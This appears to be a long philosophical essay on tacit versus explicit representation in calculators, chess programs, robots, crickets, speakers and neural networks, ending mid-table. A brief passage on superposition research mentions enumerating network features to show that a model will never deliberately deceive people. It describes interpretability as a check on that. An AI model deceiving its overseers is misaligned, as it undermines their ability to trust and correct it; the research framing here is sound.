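
From the bottom row up, the sum digits are 101, which is binary for 5.

Anyone who adds on paper knows the rule that when a column's total is too large for a single digit, you carry one to the next column. The voltages in the circuit stand for the digits of 2, 3 and 5 and for the carries, but none of them stands for the rule. The circuit carries because a wire runs from each unit's carry output to the next unit's input.

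We can see the difference by damaging the two machines. Suppose someone cuts all the carry wires, and each unit treats the missing signal as 0. The circuit still gives 3 for 2 + 1, because that sum needs no carrying, but it gives 1 for 2 + 3. It fails on exactly the sums that need a carry. If someone erases an entry from the stored table, the calculator loses the answer to only one question.

The calculator does explicitly represent the questions, the answers and "a variety of interim results", in Dennett's words as quoted by Spitzer. If it multiplies 6 by 7 by adding sevens, for example, it holds 14, 21, 28 and 35 along the way. The rules of arithmetic help explain why the circuit works, but only because the engineers knew them and designed the circuit to conform to them.

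The engineers' design determines how much of the calculator's know-how is tacit. The unit for one column has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so they could replace its gates with a stored table of eight entries, as some programmable chips do. The facts about single columns would then be explicit, but the procedure for combining columns would still be tacit in the wiring. As in the regress argument, even the calculator with 10¹⁶ stored answers needs a circuit to find the right entry for each question, and the table does not contain that circuit's search procedure.

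### An elevator with two programs

The adding circuit always has the same know-how, but Dennett also described know-how that comes and goes. His example was an automatic elevator with one program for working days and another for nights and weekends. A clock switches between the programs. On weekday mornings the elevator might return to the lobby whenever it is empty, and at weekends it might wait wherever it last stopped. On a Monday morning it then acts as if it knew that people were arriving for work, although nothing in it states this. Dennett called this "transient tacit representation".

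By Dennett's definition, the switch hardly counts as an explicit representation of whether it is a working day, even though its position depends on the calendar and the rest of the machine responds to it. Explicit representation requires a system of interpreted elements and a mechanism for reading them, and this is a single switch that connects one circuit and disconnects another. But if engineers added more switches, and circuits that responded to combinations of them, at some point it would be natural to say that the switches stood for circumstances. There may therefore be no sharp line between explicit and tacit representation.

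The elevator example also helps to explain why a system would have explicit representations. Suppose the best way to run the elevator depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is raining or whether another elevator is out of order. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and writing a separate program for each would be impractical. It is much easier to keep a record of each circumstance and let every routine read the records it needs. The engineers can then add an eleventh circumstance without doubling the number of programs, and a single record can influence many actions.

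Dennett thought that explicit representation becomes useful roughly when a system has too many routines to manage by switching between them. He added that the first explicit representations might refer only to other parts of the system, such as places in its memory. An explicit record that it is raining makes no difference unless the system already has a routine that responds to it appropriately, so explicit representation adds flexibility to tacit know-how but cannot replace it.

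### The chess program

The best-known example in Dennett's review of Fodor is a remark by the designer of a chess program about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually a mistake, because the queen is the most valuable piece and the player often has to waste moves rescuing it from weaker ones. The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the rival's queen around the board. Yet the rival program had no explicit representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

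Dennett used the example against Fodor's claim that having a belief means standing in a computational relation to an internal representation with the same content. If the designer's remark was true, the program had a belief without an internal representation of its content.

A program could come to play like this by choosing whichever move leaves its pieces, not counting pawns, with the most possible moves. After both sides open by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, White's queen has 4 possible moves. On the square g4 it would have 14. No knight or bishop move adds even half as many possible moves, so the program brings out its queen. Its scoring rule contains nothing about queens or the stage of the game.

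Nobody designed the chess program to bring its queen out early, and it would play better if it didn't, whereas the calculator adds correctly, as its engineers intended. Dennett's use of the two examples can obscure this difference. The chess example shows that a description such as "it thinks it should get its queen out early" can be useful even when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. But the example is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, because the program has a bad habit rather than a skill. Chandler suggests calling the habit a tacit desire, on the grounds that the program was meant to bring out its queen. That doesn't fit Dennett's account, in which the habit was a by-product of other processes.

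In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) argues that the designer's remark could be true for several quite different reasons. He uses "inexplicit information" for any information that a system has without containing a symbol for it, and distinguishes three ways this can happen.

The order in which a program does things can carry information. Suppose a program for finding faults in electrical circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if it never recorded this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move was aggressive enough. Few moves are aggressive early in the game, so it would turn to the queen too soon. Turning to the queen would presuppose that none of the other moves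 would do.

Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to a house that consist of two lefts, a right and "opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They contain no address, and nobody could work out where the house is without following them or using a detailed map. They also lead to the wrong house if the car has moved. Similarly, good opponents could exploit a chess program's tactics for controlling the centre of the board, so that it regularly had to bring out its queen to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins says, the designer's remark is misleading, because the goal of getting the queen out belongs to the opponent.

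The third possibility is that the program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. Cummins argues that even this doesn't settle the matter in Fodor's favour, because carrying out an instruction is different from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, without representing a rule for stretching. The text of the chess program may be stored on a disk, but it is read by the software that runs the program, never by the chess program itself. If engineers build the same program directly into a circuit, nothing reads the instruction at all. So the same instruction can be explicit for one system and tacit for another that depends on it.

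For Cummins, a belief is something a system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence. The chess program can do this with its record of where the pieces are but not with the instruction, so it doesn't believe that it should bring its queen out early. Cummins concludes that a system can have much information that it neither knows nor believes, even tacitly, and that this information is essential to explaining what the system does. Without instructions that it simply carries out, the system couldn't use its knowledge or even form representations.

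He uses appliance repair to show what is at stake. Most people whose toaster won't start recall that appliances don't work when they are unplugged, and infer that they should look at the plug. An expert just looks at the plug. Cummins thinks the novice and the expert know different things, rather than the same thing stored in different forms. The novice has a fact about appliances and the expert has a rule about what to do, and he expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of mistakes. On his view, the expert's rule is no longer knowledge if it later becomes an instruction that the system carries out without representing it.

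### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. He accepted that a machine's program may be built in, but held that the data it works on must be explicitly represented. The symbol machine that reasons about Socrates fits this description, since its thoughts are expressions but its rule of inference can be wired in. Fodor could then say that the chess program's tendency to bring out its queen is part of how it gets from one thought to the next, rather than one of its thoughts.

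This is a considerable retreat from the footnote that Dennett had objected to, which required organisms to represent the rules they follow. The regress argument no longer counts against Fodor, because he accepts its conclusion. He and Dennett may now disagree very little about the bicycle rider. Fodor's 1987 view is that the rider's brain must represent the things it computes with, perhaps including the angle of the bicycle, but need not contain the rule about steering towards the side you are falling to. Experiments would have to settle whether it does contain that rule, and either answer would be compatible with both philosophers' views.

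They still disagreed about what explains behaviour. Chandler summarises Fodor's view with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which means that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only if the system explicitly represents its content. Fodor compared talk of beliefs to talk of water. People used to call many impure liquids "water", and later learned that the H₂O in them quenched their thirst. Similarly, he thought, people attribute many beliefs, but only those that correspond to explicit internal states explain behaviour.

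The chess program suggests that Fodor was partly right to doubt the designer's remark. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts what the program will usually do, but the rule about freedom of movement explains why, and also predicts when the program will keep its queen back. The program applies this scoring rule without representing it, so the explanation doesn't involve an explicit thought about queens that the designer had detected. The example therefore also supports Dennett's view that some of the most important causes of intelligent behaviour are tacit.

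Dennett and Fodor disagree more deeply about where the data get their meaning. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, notes that Fodor counts a state's role in the system as part of what makes it a belief, but explains what the belief is about almost entirely by causal links between symbols and things in the world. Dennett thinks that content depends on function. He had already argued in his review of Fodor's earlier book that the machinery that handles an inner message helps determine what the message is about.

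The adding circuit supports Dennett's view. A high voltage on a carry wire stands for a carried 1 because of what the next unit does with it. If the same voltage went to a warning light, it would not stand for a carried 1. Symbols for things outside the machine are a harder case, and their meaning may well depend partly on causal links to those things. But to the extent that Dennett is right, the explicit data get part of their meaning from the tacit workings of the program, so Fodor cannot keep the program and the data as separate as his reply requires.

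## Whether built-in know-how counts as representation

Dennett called the calculator's know-how a kind of representation, although no part of the calculator stands for it. M. P. Smith objected in a 1988 commentary on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. Engineers design a computer's arithmetic circuit so that its outputs conform to the laws of arithmetic. But Smith wrote that a circuit at work no more contains representations of those laws than a paper airplane in flight contains representations of the laws of aerodynamics.

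If you bend up the back edges of a paper airplane's wings and put a paper clip on its nose, it will correct its own flight. When it dives, it speeds up, and the faster air pushes the tail down and the nose up. When the nose rises too far, the airplane slows down, the push weakens, and the weight at the front brings the nose down. The folds and the paper clip fully explain this behavior, even though the airplane behaves as if it knew how to avoid stalling.

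Smith accepted that there is a weak sense of "representation" that does not require anything to do the representing. A citizen has representation in Washington in roughly this sense. Smith thought that if Dennett meant only this, he had overlooked a more interesting possibility. A programmer can write a rule such as "if the machine is dead, check the plug" as a separate piece of a program, which applies the rule without reading a description of it. Smith was willing to call this kind of built-in know-how a representation of a procedure, as long as the rule was a more or less separable component at some level of the machine.

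### Robots without a central model

Some roboticists had a more practical complaint about representations. Early mobile robots used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, and a central program reasoned from the model and the robot's goals to choose actions. These robots managed in specially prepared rooms but coped badly with ordinary ones. Rodney Brooks of MIT left out the central model. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" describes robots built in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own.

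One of these robots had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers, but no map of the room and no stored plan. The bottom layer treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and turned the robot in the direction of the combined force. The middle layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to these forces as a pull. The top layer picked out distant places and steered the robot toward them. Each higher layer overrode some of the signals in the layer below, so removing the top one would still have left a robot that wandered about without hitting things.

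Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected soda cans. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The hand could close without a signal from the rest of the robot that a can was there, so Herbert would also take a can that a person held out.

Brooks expected someone to reply that his robots did have representations, but implicit ones. Spitzer reports that Brooks disliked this suggestion because the robots' internal states differed from standard representations in too many ways. In particular, the robots had no choices to make, since the state of the world largely determined what they did.

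But Brooks's robots did have some fairly ordinary representations. The sonar readings stood for the distances to obstacles, and other parts of the robot used them as such, so they seem to satisfy even Dennett's definition of explicit representation. Brooks later clarified that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but that a robot could have "partial models of the world" (quoted in Anna Jordanous's 2020 history of the debate, also called *Intelligence without Representation*). His robots are therefore good evidence that a machine can get around a room without a central model, but weaker evidence that it can do so without representing anything.

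### How a cricket finds a mate

Barbara Webb's work on crickets is a harder case for anyone who expects to find representations. Male crickets sing in regular bursts of an almost pure tone, usually at 4 to 5 kHz. A female has to recognize the song of her own species, locate its source and walk there. In *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, Webb and Harrison describe a wheeled robot that does all three with two artificial ears and four artificial neurons. An engineer might instead have used a separate component for each task.

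Much of the cricket's ability to locate sound comes from the structure of its ears. They are on its front legs and joined by a tube, so sound reaches each eardrum from both the outside and the inside. The robot imitates this with two microphones 18 mm apart. Sound takes about 53 microseconds to travel that far, which is a quarter of a cycle at 4.7 kHz. For each ear, a circuit takes that ear's microphone signal and subtracts the other one, delayed by another 53 microseconds.

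Suppose the song comes from directly to the left. It reaches the right microphone 53 microseconds late, and the circuit delays the left signal by the same amount before subtracting it. The two signals are then identical, so the right ear's output is zero. At the left ear, the signal from the right is late by 106 microseconds, or half a cycle. Its peaks line up with the other signal's troughs, and subtracting it doubles the output. For a tone of frequency f, the left ear's output is

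2 |sin(2πfτ)|

times the original signal, where τ is 53 microseconds. This is 2 at 4.7 kHz, about 1.4 at half that frequency and 0 at twice that frequency. At 9.4 kHz both ears are silent and the robot has nothing to steer by. The arrangement that tells the robot where a sound is also makes it bad at locating sounds of the wrong pitch.

The neurons deal with rhythm in a similar way. Each ear drives an input neuron, which excites an output neuron on its own side and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side. The input neuron on the louder side fires first, so the robot turns that way. But the connections weaken quickly with use and need a gap in the sound to recover, and an output neuron usually needs several fresh bursts close together before it fires. It therefore usually doesn't fire if the song is too fast for the connections to recover, or so slow that the effect of one burst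 fades before the next arrives.

Webb and Harrison played bursts of a 4.7 kHz tone to the robot, repeating them at nine different intervals from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, did best between 34 and 50, and did not track it at the others. Real female crickets have a very similar preference.

The robot also reproduced behaviour that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser. When a song comes from overhead and a continuous tone from one side, female crickets turn away from the tone, as though they had checked the sound on each side for the song's rhythm and compared the results. The robot turned away too, without any such comparison. The tone filled the song's gaps on one side, so the output neuron on the other side was more likely to fire.

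The philosopher Andy Clark made the robot well known and remarked that it did not obviously use "anything worth calling internal representations". Webb (2001), in *View From the Boundary*, argues that the word "representation" can mislead biologists. Neuroscientists often say that firing represents a stimulus when they mean only that the two vary together, as the current in a wire varies with the position of a switch. Crickets trivially have representations in that sense, because nobody doubts that their neurons help control their behavior. A much bolder claim is that something in the cricket stands in for the song as the word "cricket" stands in for the insect. Webb thinks that researchers who slide from one sense to the other end up looking for a part of the brain that identifies the song, when there may not be one.

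The robot shows how this could happen. In 1984 a biologist reported "recognition" neurons in the cricket's brain, whose firing rates closely matched how likely the cricket was to track different songs. The firing rates of the robot's output neurons match its preferences just as well. But those rates have no role in its behaviour, because the robot turns before anything could measure them. The order and timing of individual spikes control its turning.

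Webb's stricter sense of representation, however, requires the user of a representation to have independent access to the thing represented, as a scientist can both hear a word and look at what it names. Hardly any brain state would meet this requirement, and even most of the states that Baker and colleagues allow at their most demanding level would fail it.

Webb and Harrison said only that the evidence available to them did not require a more complicated explanation than the robot. Later recordings from real crickets suggest a more complicated mechanism. Mann, Erregger and colleagues (2024), in *Resonant song recognition and the evolution of acoustic communication in crickets*, describe five neurons that recognise the song in the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. The first copies the song's rhythm into the brain. The second responds to this copy and inhibits the third, which rebounds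 when the inhibition stops at the end of each pulse of sound. The fourth fires only if the rebound coincides with a delayed signal from the first, which happens only when the pulses have the right rhythm. The fifth sharpens this selectivity, and its responses to different songs match the females' behaviour.

This cricket therefore seems to have the separate recogniser that the robot lacks, but none of its five neurons represents the correct rhythm. The rhythm the cricket recognises depends on how long the rebound takes. According to *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets*, the rebound peaks about 40 milliseconds after a pulse ends, which is about one period of the song. The last neuron's firing may well represent that the right song is playing, but the standard for the right song is built into the timing. The calculator likewise represents its answers explicitly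 and its rules tacitly.

It is less clear how the recogniser controls walking, and *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity* calls the link between recognition and steering poorly understood. In *Tolerant pattern recognition*, females did not steer towards odd-sounding chirps played alone. They did when the odd chirps were mixed with normal ones, and they steered more strongly as the share of normal chirps rose. Zhang and Hedwig (2023), in *Sound processing in the cricket brain*, compared brain recordings with steering and found no sign that the last neuron in the circuit accounted for steering towards unattractive sounds. They suggest that networks in the thorax, outside the brain, organise this steering. If so, a cricket can steer towards sounds that its recogniser would reject, which the four-neuron robot could not do.

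*The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019) also raises the possibility that crickets have a different kind of internal representation. The question came up when Webb's group gave the robot eyes. Like many animals, crickets turn to follow their surroundings if everything they see starts to rotate, which keeps them from drifting off course. The robot now had the same reflex, but when it turned left towards a song, it saw the world rotate to the right, and the reflex turned it back.

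Webb and Harrison solved this by switching the reflex off whenever the robot turned towards sound. It then behaved as if it knew it had caused the movement it was seeing, much as Dennett's elevator behaved as if it knew it was a working day. Fruit flies have a more elaborate solution. When a tethered fly tries to turn, the neurons behind this reflex receive an internal signal opposite in direction to the expected visual movement and about the right size to cancel it. Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush had proposed that predictions of this kind are the simplest states that deserve to be called full-blooded representations. Unlike the robot's switch, which can only be on or off, the fly's signal can be too large or too small for the turn, so it makes sense to call it wrong.

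### Dretske's two conditions

Spitzer thinks that critics such as Brooks, Clark and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have good arguments against explicit representations but are wrong to give up on representation. Dreyfus argued that common sense consists of skills and that nobody could give it to a computer as a set of facts. An intelligent system has to obtain and use information about its surroundings, and Spitzer counts whatever conveys information as some sort of representation. Webb would say that this makes Spitzer's claim trivial, so his more specific argument is a better one to examine.

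The philosopher Fred Dretske set two conditions for representation. A state must carry information about something, and it must have the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke has no such function. A state can get its function from design, learning or natural selection.

Spitzer argues that built-in know-how meets both conditions. A swimmer who learns to do a flip-turn has gained information about how to do it, and something in the swimmer's nervous system must carry that information. The calculator's circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic, and its engineers gave it that function. The cricket's ears and neurons carry information about how to find a mate, and natural selection gave them that function.

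The argument depends on what "information" means. Dretske's first condition is usually read in a technical sense, in which a state carries information about a property if the property reliably causes the state. The calculator's circuit can't carry information about the laws of arithmetic in this sense, because those laws never vary and don't cause anything. Spitzer therefore uses an everyday sense, which Dretske also used, in which something carries information about a subject if someone could learn about the subject from it. An engineer could learn a method of adding by taking the circuit apart. But a child could also learn how to make a paper airplane that flies by unfolding a good one, so the airplane carries information in this sense too.

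The second condition concerns function, and the airplane has one because somebody folded it to fly. Spitzer could reply that its function is to fly, not to carry information about flying, but by the same reasoning the circuit's function is only to add. We can learn from a corkscrew how to pull a cork, but that does not make teaching its function. Either the circuit and the airplane both meet the second condition or neither does, so Spitzer's argument does not answer Smith's comparison.

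The cricket example comes somewhat closer to Dretske's technical sense of information, because the structure of the female's ears depends on what the males sing. If males had evolved a higher-pitched song, females with differently tuned ears would have found more mates. But this dependence works over many generations, not within the life of one cricket. Here too, natural selection favoured ears that helped females reach males, which does not by itself show that the ears have the function of carrying information about the song.

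Chandler avoids this difficulty by defining tacit belief in terms of function alone. A creature tacitly believes whatever has to be true for one of its traits to do its job, provided it has no internal state that checks whether it is true. A female cricket would then tacitly believe that songs with a certain pitch and rhythm come from males of her species. When she walks up to a loudspeaker playing such a song, the belief is false, so the account allows for mistakes. It also explains why planets do not tacitly know Kepler's laws, because moving in an ellipse is not a job that a planet's traits evolved to do.

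A paper airplane does have a function, though, and it needs air to perform it. Chandler's definition mentions only organisms, so it would not let us say that the airplane believes in air. But the same restriction would exclude the calculator, one of Chandler's own examples. Even among organisms, the account applies widely, and Chandler is happy to say that a fungus that traps roundworms wants to kill and eat them.

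Dretske himself set a stricter requirement, that a tacit belief must connect states that already represent something. Chandler describes Dretske's example of a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes. The rat has an internal state for its hunger and another for the light, but none for the fact that pressing the lever will bring food. Dretske counted the rat's grasp of this fact as a tacit belief because it connects the other two states. The calculator meets the requirement because its circuits connect states that stand for numbers, but the airplane has no states that stand for anything. The cricket meets the requirement only if the activity of its neurons represents the song, which Webb questioned.

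### A hundred sentences

Dretske's requirement excludes the airplane, but it doesn't determine which rule a system tacitly knows. The table of sums and the adding circuit both connect states that stand for numbers, and they give the same answers. The philosopher Gareth Evans worked on a similar problem in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He thought there could be a fact about which of two grammars a speaker tacitly knows even if both allow exactly the same sentences, whereas Quine's story of the Danish boys had suggested that there may be no such fact.

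He imagined a tiny language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence joins a predicate to a name, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose that "a" stands for Harry and "F" means "is bald". One theory of this language has a separate axiom for each sentence:

- "Fa" is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- "Ga" is true if and only if Harry is happy.
- And so on, for 98 more sentences.

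Another theory has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them:

- "a" refers to Harry.
- "F" applies to a thing if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.

These three axioms imply that "Fa" is true if and only if Harry is bald. The second theory gives every sentence the same meaning as the first theory does, but it uses 21 axioms instead of 100.

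For Evans, tacitly knowing the theory with 100 axioms means having 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. A speaker who tacitly knows the other theory has one disposition for each word, which helps them understand every sentence containing that word. Evans meant these dispositions to be real states with causes and effects, so they should have observable effects on how people learn and forget.

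Suppose a teacher explains only the 19 sentences that contain "a", "F" or both. These sentences include every word of the language, so a speaker with a disposition for each word should understand the other 81 without further teaching, but a speaker who learns sentences one by one has no basis for understanding any of those 81.

The same is true of loss. If an injury destroys what the speaker knows about "a", the speaker should lose exactly the ten sentences that contain it and keep the other 90. Someone with 100 separate dispositions could lose the same ten, but it would be an odd coincidence. If the injury destroyed ten dispositions at random, the chance that the ten sentences would share a word is less than one in 800 billion.

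The philosopher Martin Davies added evidence from how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker hears "Fa" in a context that makes it clear that "F" means "is hungry". If the speaker immediately reinterprets "Fb" and the other "F" sentences too, this suggests that a single state underlay their understanding of all ten sentences.

None of these tests is conclusive. A speaker might store 100 separate meanings but keep all the sentences about Harry in the same part of the brain, where one injury could destroy them. Or a speaker might notice a change in one sentence and consciously work out what it means for the others.

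Evans did not think that this kind of tacit knowledge was belief. A person who believes that some food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy. A rat that has learned to avoid the food after getting sick simply avoids it. Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge of the axioms was more like the rat's state, because it serves only to produce an understanding of sentences. This fits Cummins's view that the chess program does not believe the instructions it carries out, but Evans still called the speaker's state tacit knowledge.

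### One cause for many transitions

In a series of papers beginning in the 1980s, Davies turned Evans's idea into a general condition. A system tacitly knows a rule if its transitions from input to output fit the rule and a single state of the system causally explains them all. In Evans's language, the ten transitions from hearing a sentence with "a" to understanding it as a claim about Harry must have a common cause. The structure of causes in the speaker must mirror that of derivations in the theory.

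The subtitle of one of Davies's papers is a question about whether a five per cent difference can matter. The difference is between a theory with 21 axioms and one with 20. The smaller theory has no separate axiom for combining words because its predicate axioms do that job. For example, one of them says that a sentence that joins "F" to a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. On Davies's condition, a speaker who tacitly knows one theory really does differ from a speaker who tacitly knows the other. With 21 axioms, a single state contributes to understanding all 100 sentences, and damage to it could make the speaker unable to understand any of them, even if the speaker could still point to Harry on hearing "a". With 20, damage to a single state would not have this effect.

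The condition also distinguishes the two ways of building a calculator. In a table of the 100 sums of two digits, the entry for 2 + 3 plays no part in answering 4 + 4. The circuit that looks up entries contributes to every answer, but it would work equally well if the entries were wrong, so it doesn't explain why the answers are sums. The table machine therefore gives correct sums without tacitly knowing how to add.

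The machine would gain some tacit knowledge if the engineers added a circuit that puts the smaller digit first before looking up the answer. The table would then need only 55 entries, because 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 would share one. The circuit would be a common cause of the matching answers in all such pairs. By Davies's condition, the machine would tacitly know that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, even though it still wouldn't know how to add.

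The adding circuit meets the condition for addition, because all of its 27 units contribute to every sum. Even for 2 + 3, the units in the higher columns have to produce zeros. But the circuit has no single state for the carrying rule, because each column has its own unit. If someone cuts the carry wire from the ones column, the circuit gives 0 for 1 + 1 but still gives 4 for 2 + 2. We should probably say that it contains the know-how for carrying 27 times, once in each column.

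Engineers can also build an adder that reuses one unit for each column in turn and stores the carry between steps. If that store breaks, the adder gets both 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 wrong. It has a single state for carrying, although it gives the same answers as the 27-unit circuit when both are working. Davies's condition therefore makes Smith's request for a separable component precise.

Davies's account also gives different results from Chandler's. Chandler discusses a neural network, described by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, that gives answers about an electrical circuit that fit Ohm's law. The relations the network has learned may only approximate the law, but Chandler would still credit it with tacit knowledge of the law because its function is to produce answers that fit. Davies would do so only if a single state explained all of those answers. He doubted that connectionist networks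 in general would meet this condition, whereas Céline Budding has argued that large language models might.

The robot cricket has common causes of this kind. The fixed delay between its ears explains all its responses to pitch, and the way its connections weaken with use explains all its responses to rhythm. But the same connections also help turn the robot towards the sound, so damaging them would affect both recognition and steering. In the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, if biologists have interpreted the recordings correctly, an experimenter could silence the recogniser without disabling steering. Evans's tests for speakers can therefore be useful for insects too, even though no one supposes that a cricket knows a theory.

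### What depends on the word

Smith, Dennett and Spitzer agree on how a calculator works. Whether its know-how counts as "representation" depends on how we use the word, and Smith's weak sense and Spitzer's broad one are both consistent with the facts. The choice can still affect research. As Webb feared, biologists who expect every ability to have its own representation may search for recognisers that do not exist.

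Even if everyone agreed on what counts as representation, other questions would remain that experiments can help to answer. One is whether a speaker of Evans's language has 100, 21 or 20 states. Another is whether a cricket has a separate recogniser or recognises songs only in the course of steering towards them. A third is whether an insect predicts what it will see when it turns or just switches off a reflex.

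The paper airplane is harder to classify. Unlike the calculator, whose inputs and outputs stand for numbers, the airplane has inputs and outputs that don't stand for anything. Davies's condition presupposes this difference, because it describes transitions between states that already have content. We can use it to identify the rule that connects a cricket's hearing to its walking, but not to determine whether the activity in the cricket's ears is about a male, a song or nothing.

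## Whether tacit knowledge escapes descriptions in terms of stimuli

If a bicycle rider's know-how lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons, no separate brain state represents it. A neuroscientist could apparently list what every neuron responds to and still leave out the know-how. Joseph Emerson raised this worry in the 2024 review of research on brains and networks. Whether the worry is justified depends on what we want the list for.

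### Why researchers describe brain activity by stimuli

A stimulus description makes predictions that researchers can test. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells", which fire mainly when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. To test whether a cell stands for the north-east corner of a box, researchers can put a rat there, then elsewhere, and compare how often the cell fires. An encoding model also predicts how strongly a neuron will respond to stimuli that the researchers have not yet shown. Claims about tacit knowledge are harder to test, because testing them usually requires the kind of damage or retraining that Gareth Evans imagined for speakers of his hundred-sentence language.

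Many neuroscientists also include the outside world in their definition of "representation". For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) emailed 266 researchers who had published on place cells or on programs that read the content of brain scans, and asked for their intuitive definition of the word. Of the 102 who answered, all but one required both something neural and something in the environment for it to stand for. Some called the second part "the external world", some called it "the stimulus", and others named behaviour or the state of the animal, which could include hunger. Vilarroya's own minimal definition, which he thought most of them could accept, is a pattern of neural activity that stands for some feature of the environment. This definition excludes any representation of the rider's steering rule, whether explicit or tacit, because the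 rule is not part of the environment.

The near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because Vilarroya wrote only to researchers whose papers already used "representation" for something that stands for a feature or stimulus in the world. He also concluded that a representation must be able to function when the thing it stands for is absent, as in planning or remembering. For example, the cell for the corner might fire while a rat in the middle of the box is choosing where to go. The cell would still stand for the corner, even though the corner is not the present stimulus.

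In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) showed researchers made-up reports of brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures of faces and houses. The researchers rated six descriptions of the activity, including that it "represents" the stimulus and that it "responds to" it. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus, although a very large majority of respondents said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations. Their answers about the activity clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average did not come from strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out. There was also no sign that respondents were more willing to say the activity represented the stimulus if a larger network used the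 activity.

The same respondents readily agreed that the activity responded to the stimulus. This still describes the activity in terms of a stimulus, so the results cast more doubt on the word "represents" than on describing brain activity by what triggers it. But every report concerned a response to a picture, so the survey could not show what the respondents would say about a state that no present stimulus causes.

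### A catalogue of features

Some researchers hoped that a list of this kind could eventually cover an entire artificial network. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point is that a pattern of activations h is a sum of directions,

h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

where each direction d stands for one feature and the number s in front of it measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of their examples of features are properties of the input, from curves and dog heads to famous people. If the directions overlap a little, a network can represent more features than it has units, at the cost of some interference between them. They call this superposition.

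Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" because such a list could help show that a network will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. But they did not expect the list to be enough, because a network that represents the world will probably have features for deception. They thought it would be more useful to show that these features play no part in certain circuits, which requires knowing how features affect each other.

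### The inference from tacit knowledge

Emerson only raised a possibility, but we can turn it into an argument:

1. Some of what a system knows is tacit, so none of its internal states stands for it.
2. A stimulus description gives the stimuli that an internal state stands for or responds to.
3. So stimulus descriptions of all the internal states would leave out some of what the system knows.
4. So stimulus descriptions cannot fully describe the system.

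Step 3 does not follow, because tacit knowledge affects how internal states respond. A table of the adding unit's responses shows that it adds, even though the unit contains no statement about sums.

Such a table exists for every unit in a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. If x is the input and W stands for all the weights, the activations are

h = g(x; W)

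for some function g. Once training is over, W stays the same, so each activation depends only on the input. Someone could in principle list every possible input and write the activation next to it. This is a description by inputs, however much of the network's knowledge is tacit. It may be useless, of course. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the list would have 2⁷⁸⁴ lines, which is about 10²³⁶.

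Brains have loops, and so do many artificial networks. The activations at time t then also depend on the activations just before:

h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t); W)

If a unit switches between on and off each time a light flashes, the latest flash alone doesn't determine its state. If it started off, it is on after an odd number of flashes and off after an even number. More generally, we can replace h(t−1) with the formula for the previous moment, and repeat this until we reach the starting state h(0). This shows that the present activations depend on h(0) and on every input since then. A description in terms of inputs therefore still exists, but it has to include past inputs and the starting state. If a light can either flash or not at each of 100 moments, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories. In a living brain, such a description is even harder to give, because activity varies randomly and nobody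 knows the starting state.

The argument is right about weights, however, because they stay the same whatever the stimulus. But explicit knowledge can escape stimulus descriptions for the same reason. In Fodor's story about tying shoes, the instructions in the little man's book are the same whatever the laces are doing. Similarly, if the rider's brain stored an explicit steering rule in some lasting form, a list of the neurons' preferred stimuli would not capture the rule, though it might capture the brain's activity while reading it. Whether knowledge escapes these descriptions therefore depends on whether it lies in something that varies with the input, not on whether it is tacit or explicit.

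### One pair of units, two tasks

A very small network shows what can go missing. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, A and B. All three units add up their weighted inputs and turn on if the total reaches a threshold:

- A turns on if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so it detects that at least one input is on.
- B turns on if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, so it detects that both inputs are on.
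- The output turns on if A − B is at least 1.

The output is then on if exactly one input is on, like the XOR gates in the adding circuit. A staircase light with a switch on each floor can work this way. If we change only the weight from B to the output, from −1 to 0, the output turns on whenever A does, so the network computes ordinary "or". A doorbell with two buttons works like this.

| x₁, x₂ | A | B | Output if B's weight is −1 | Output if B's weight is 0 |
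|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
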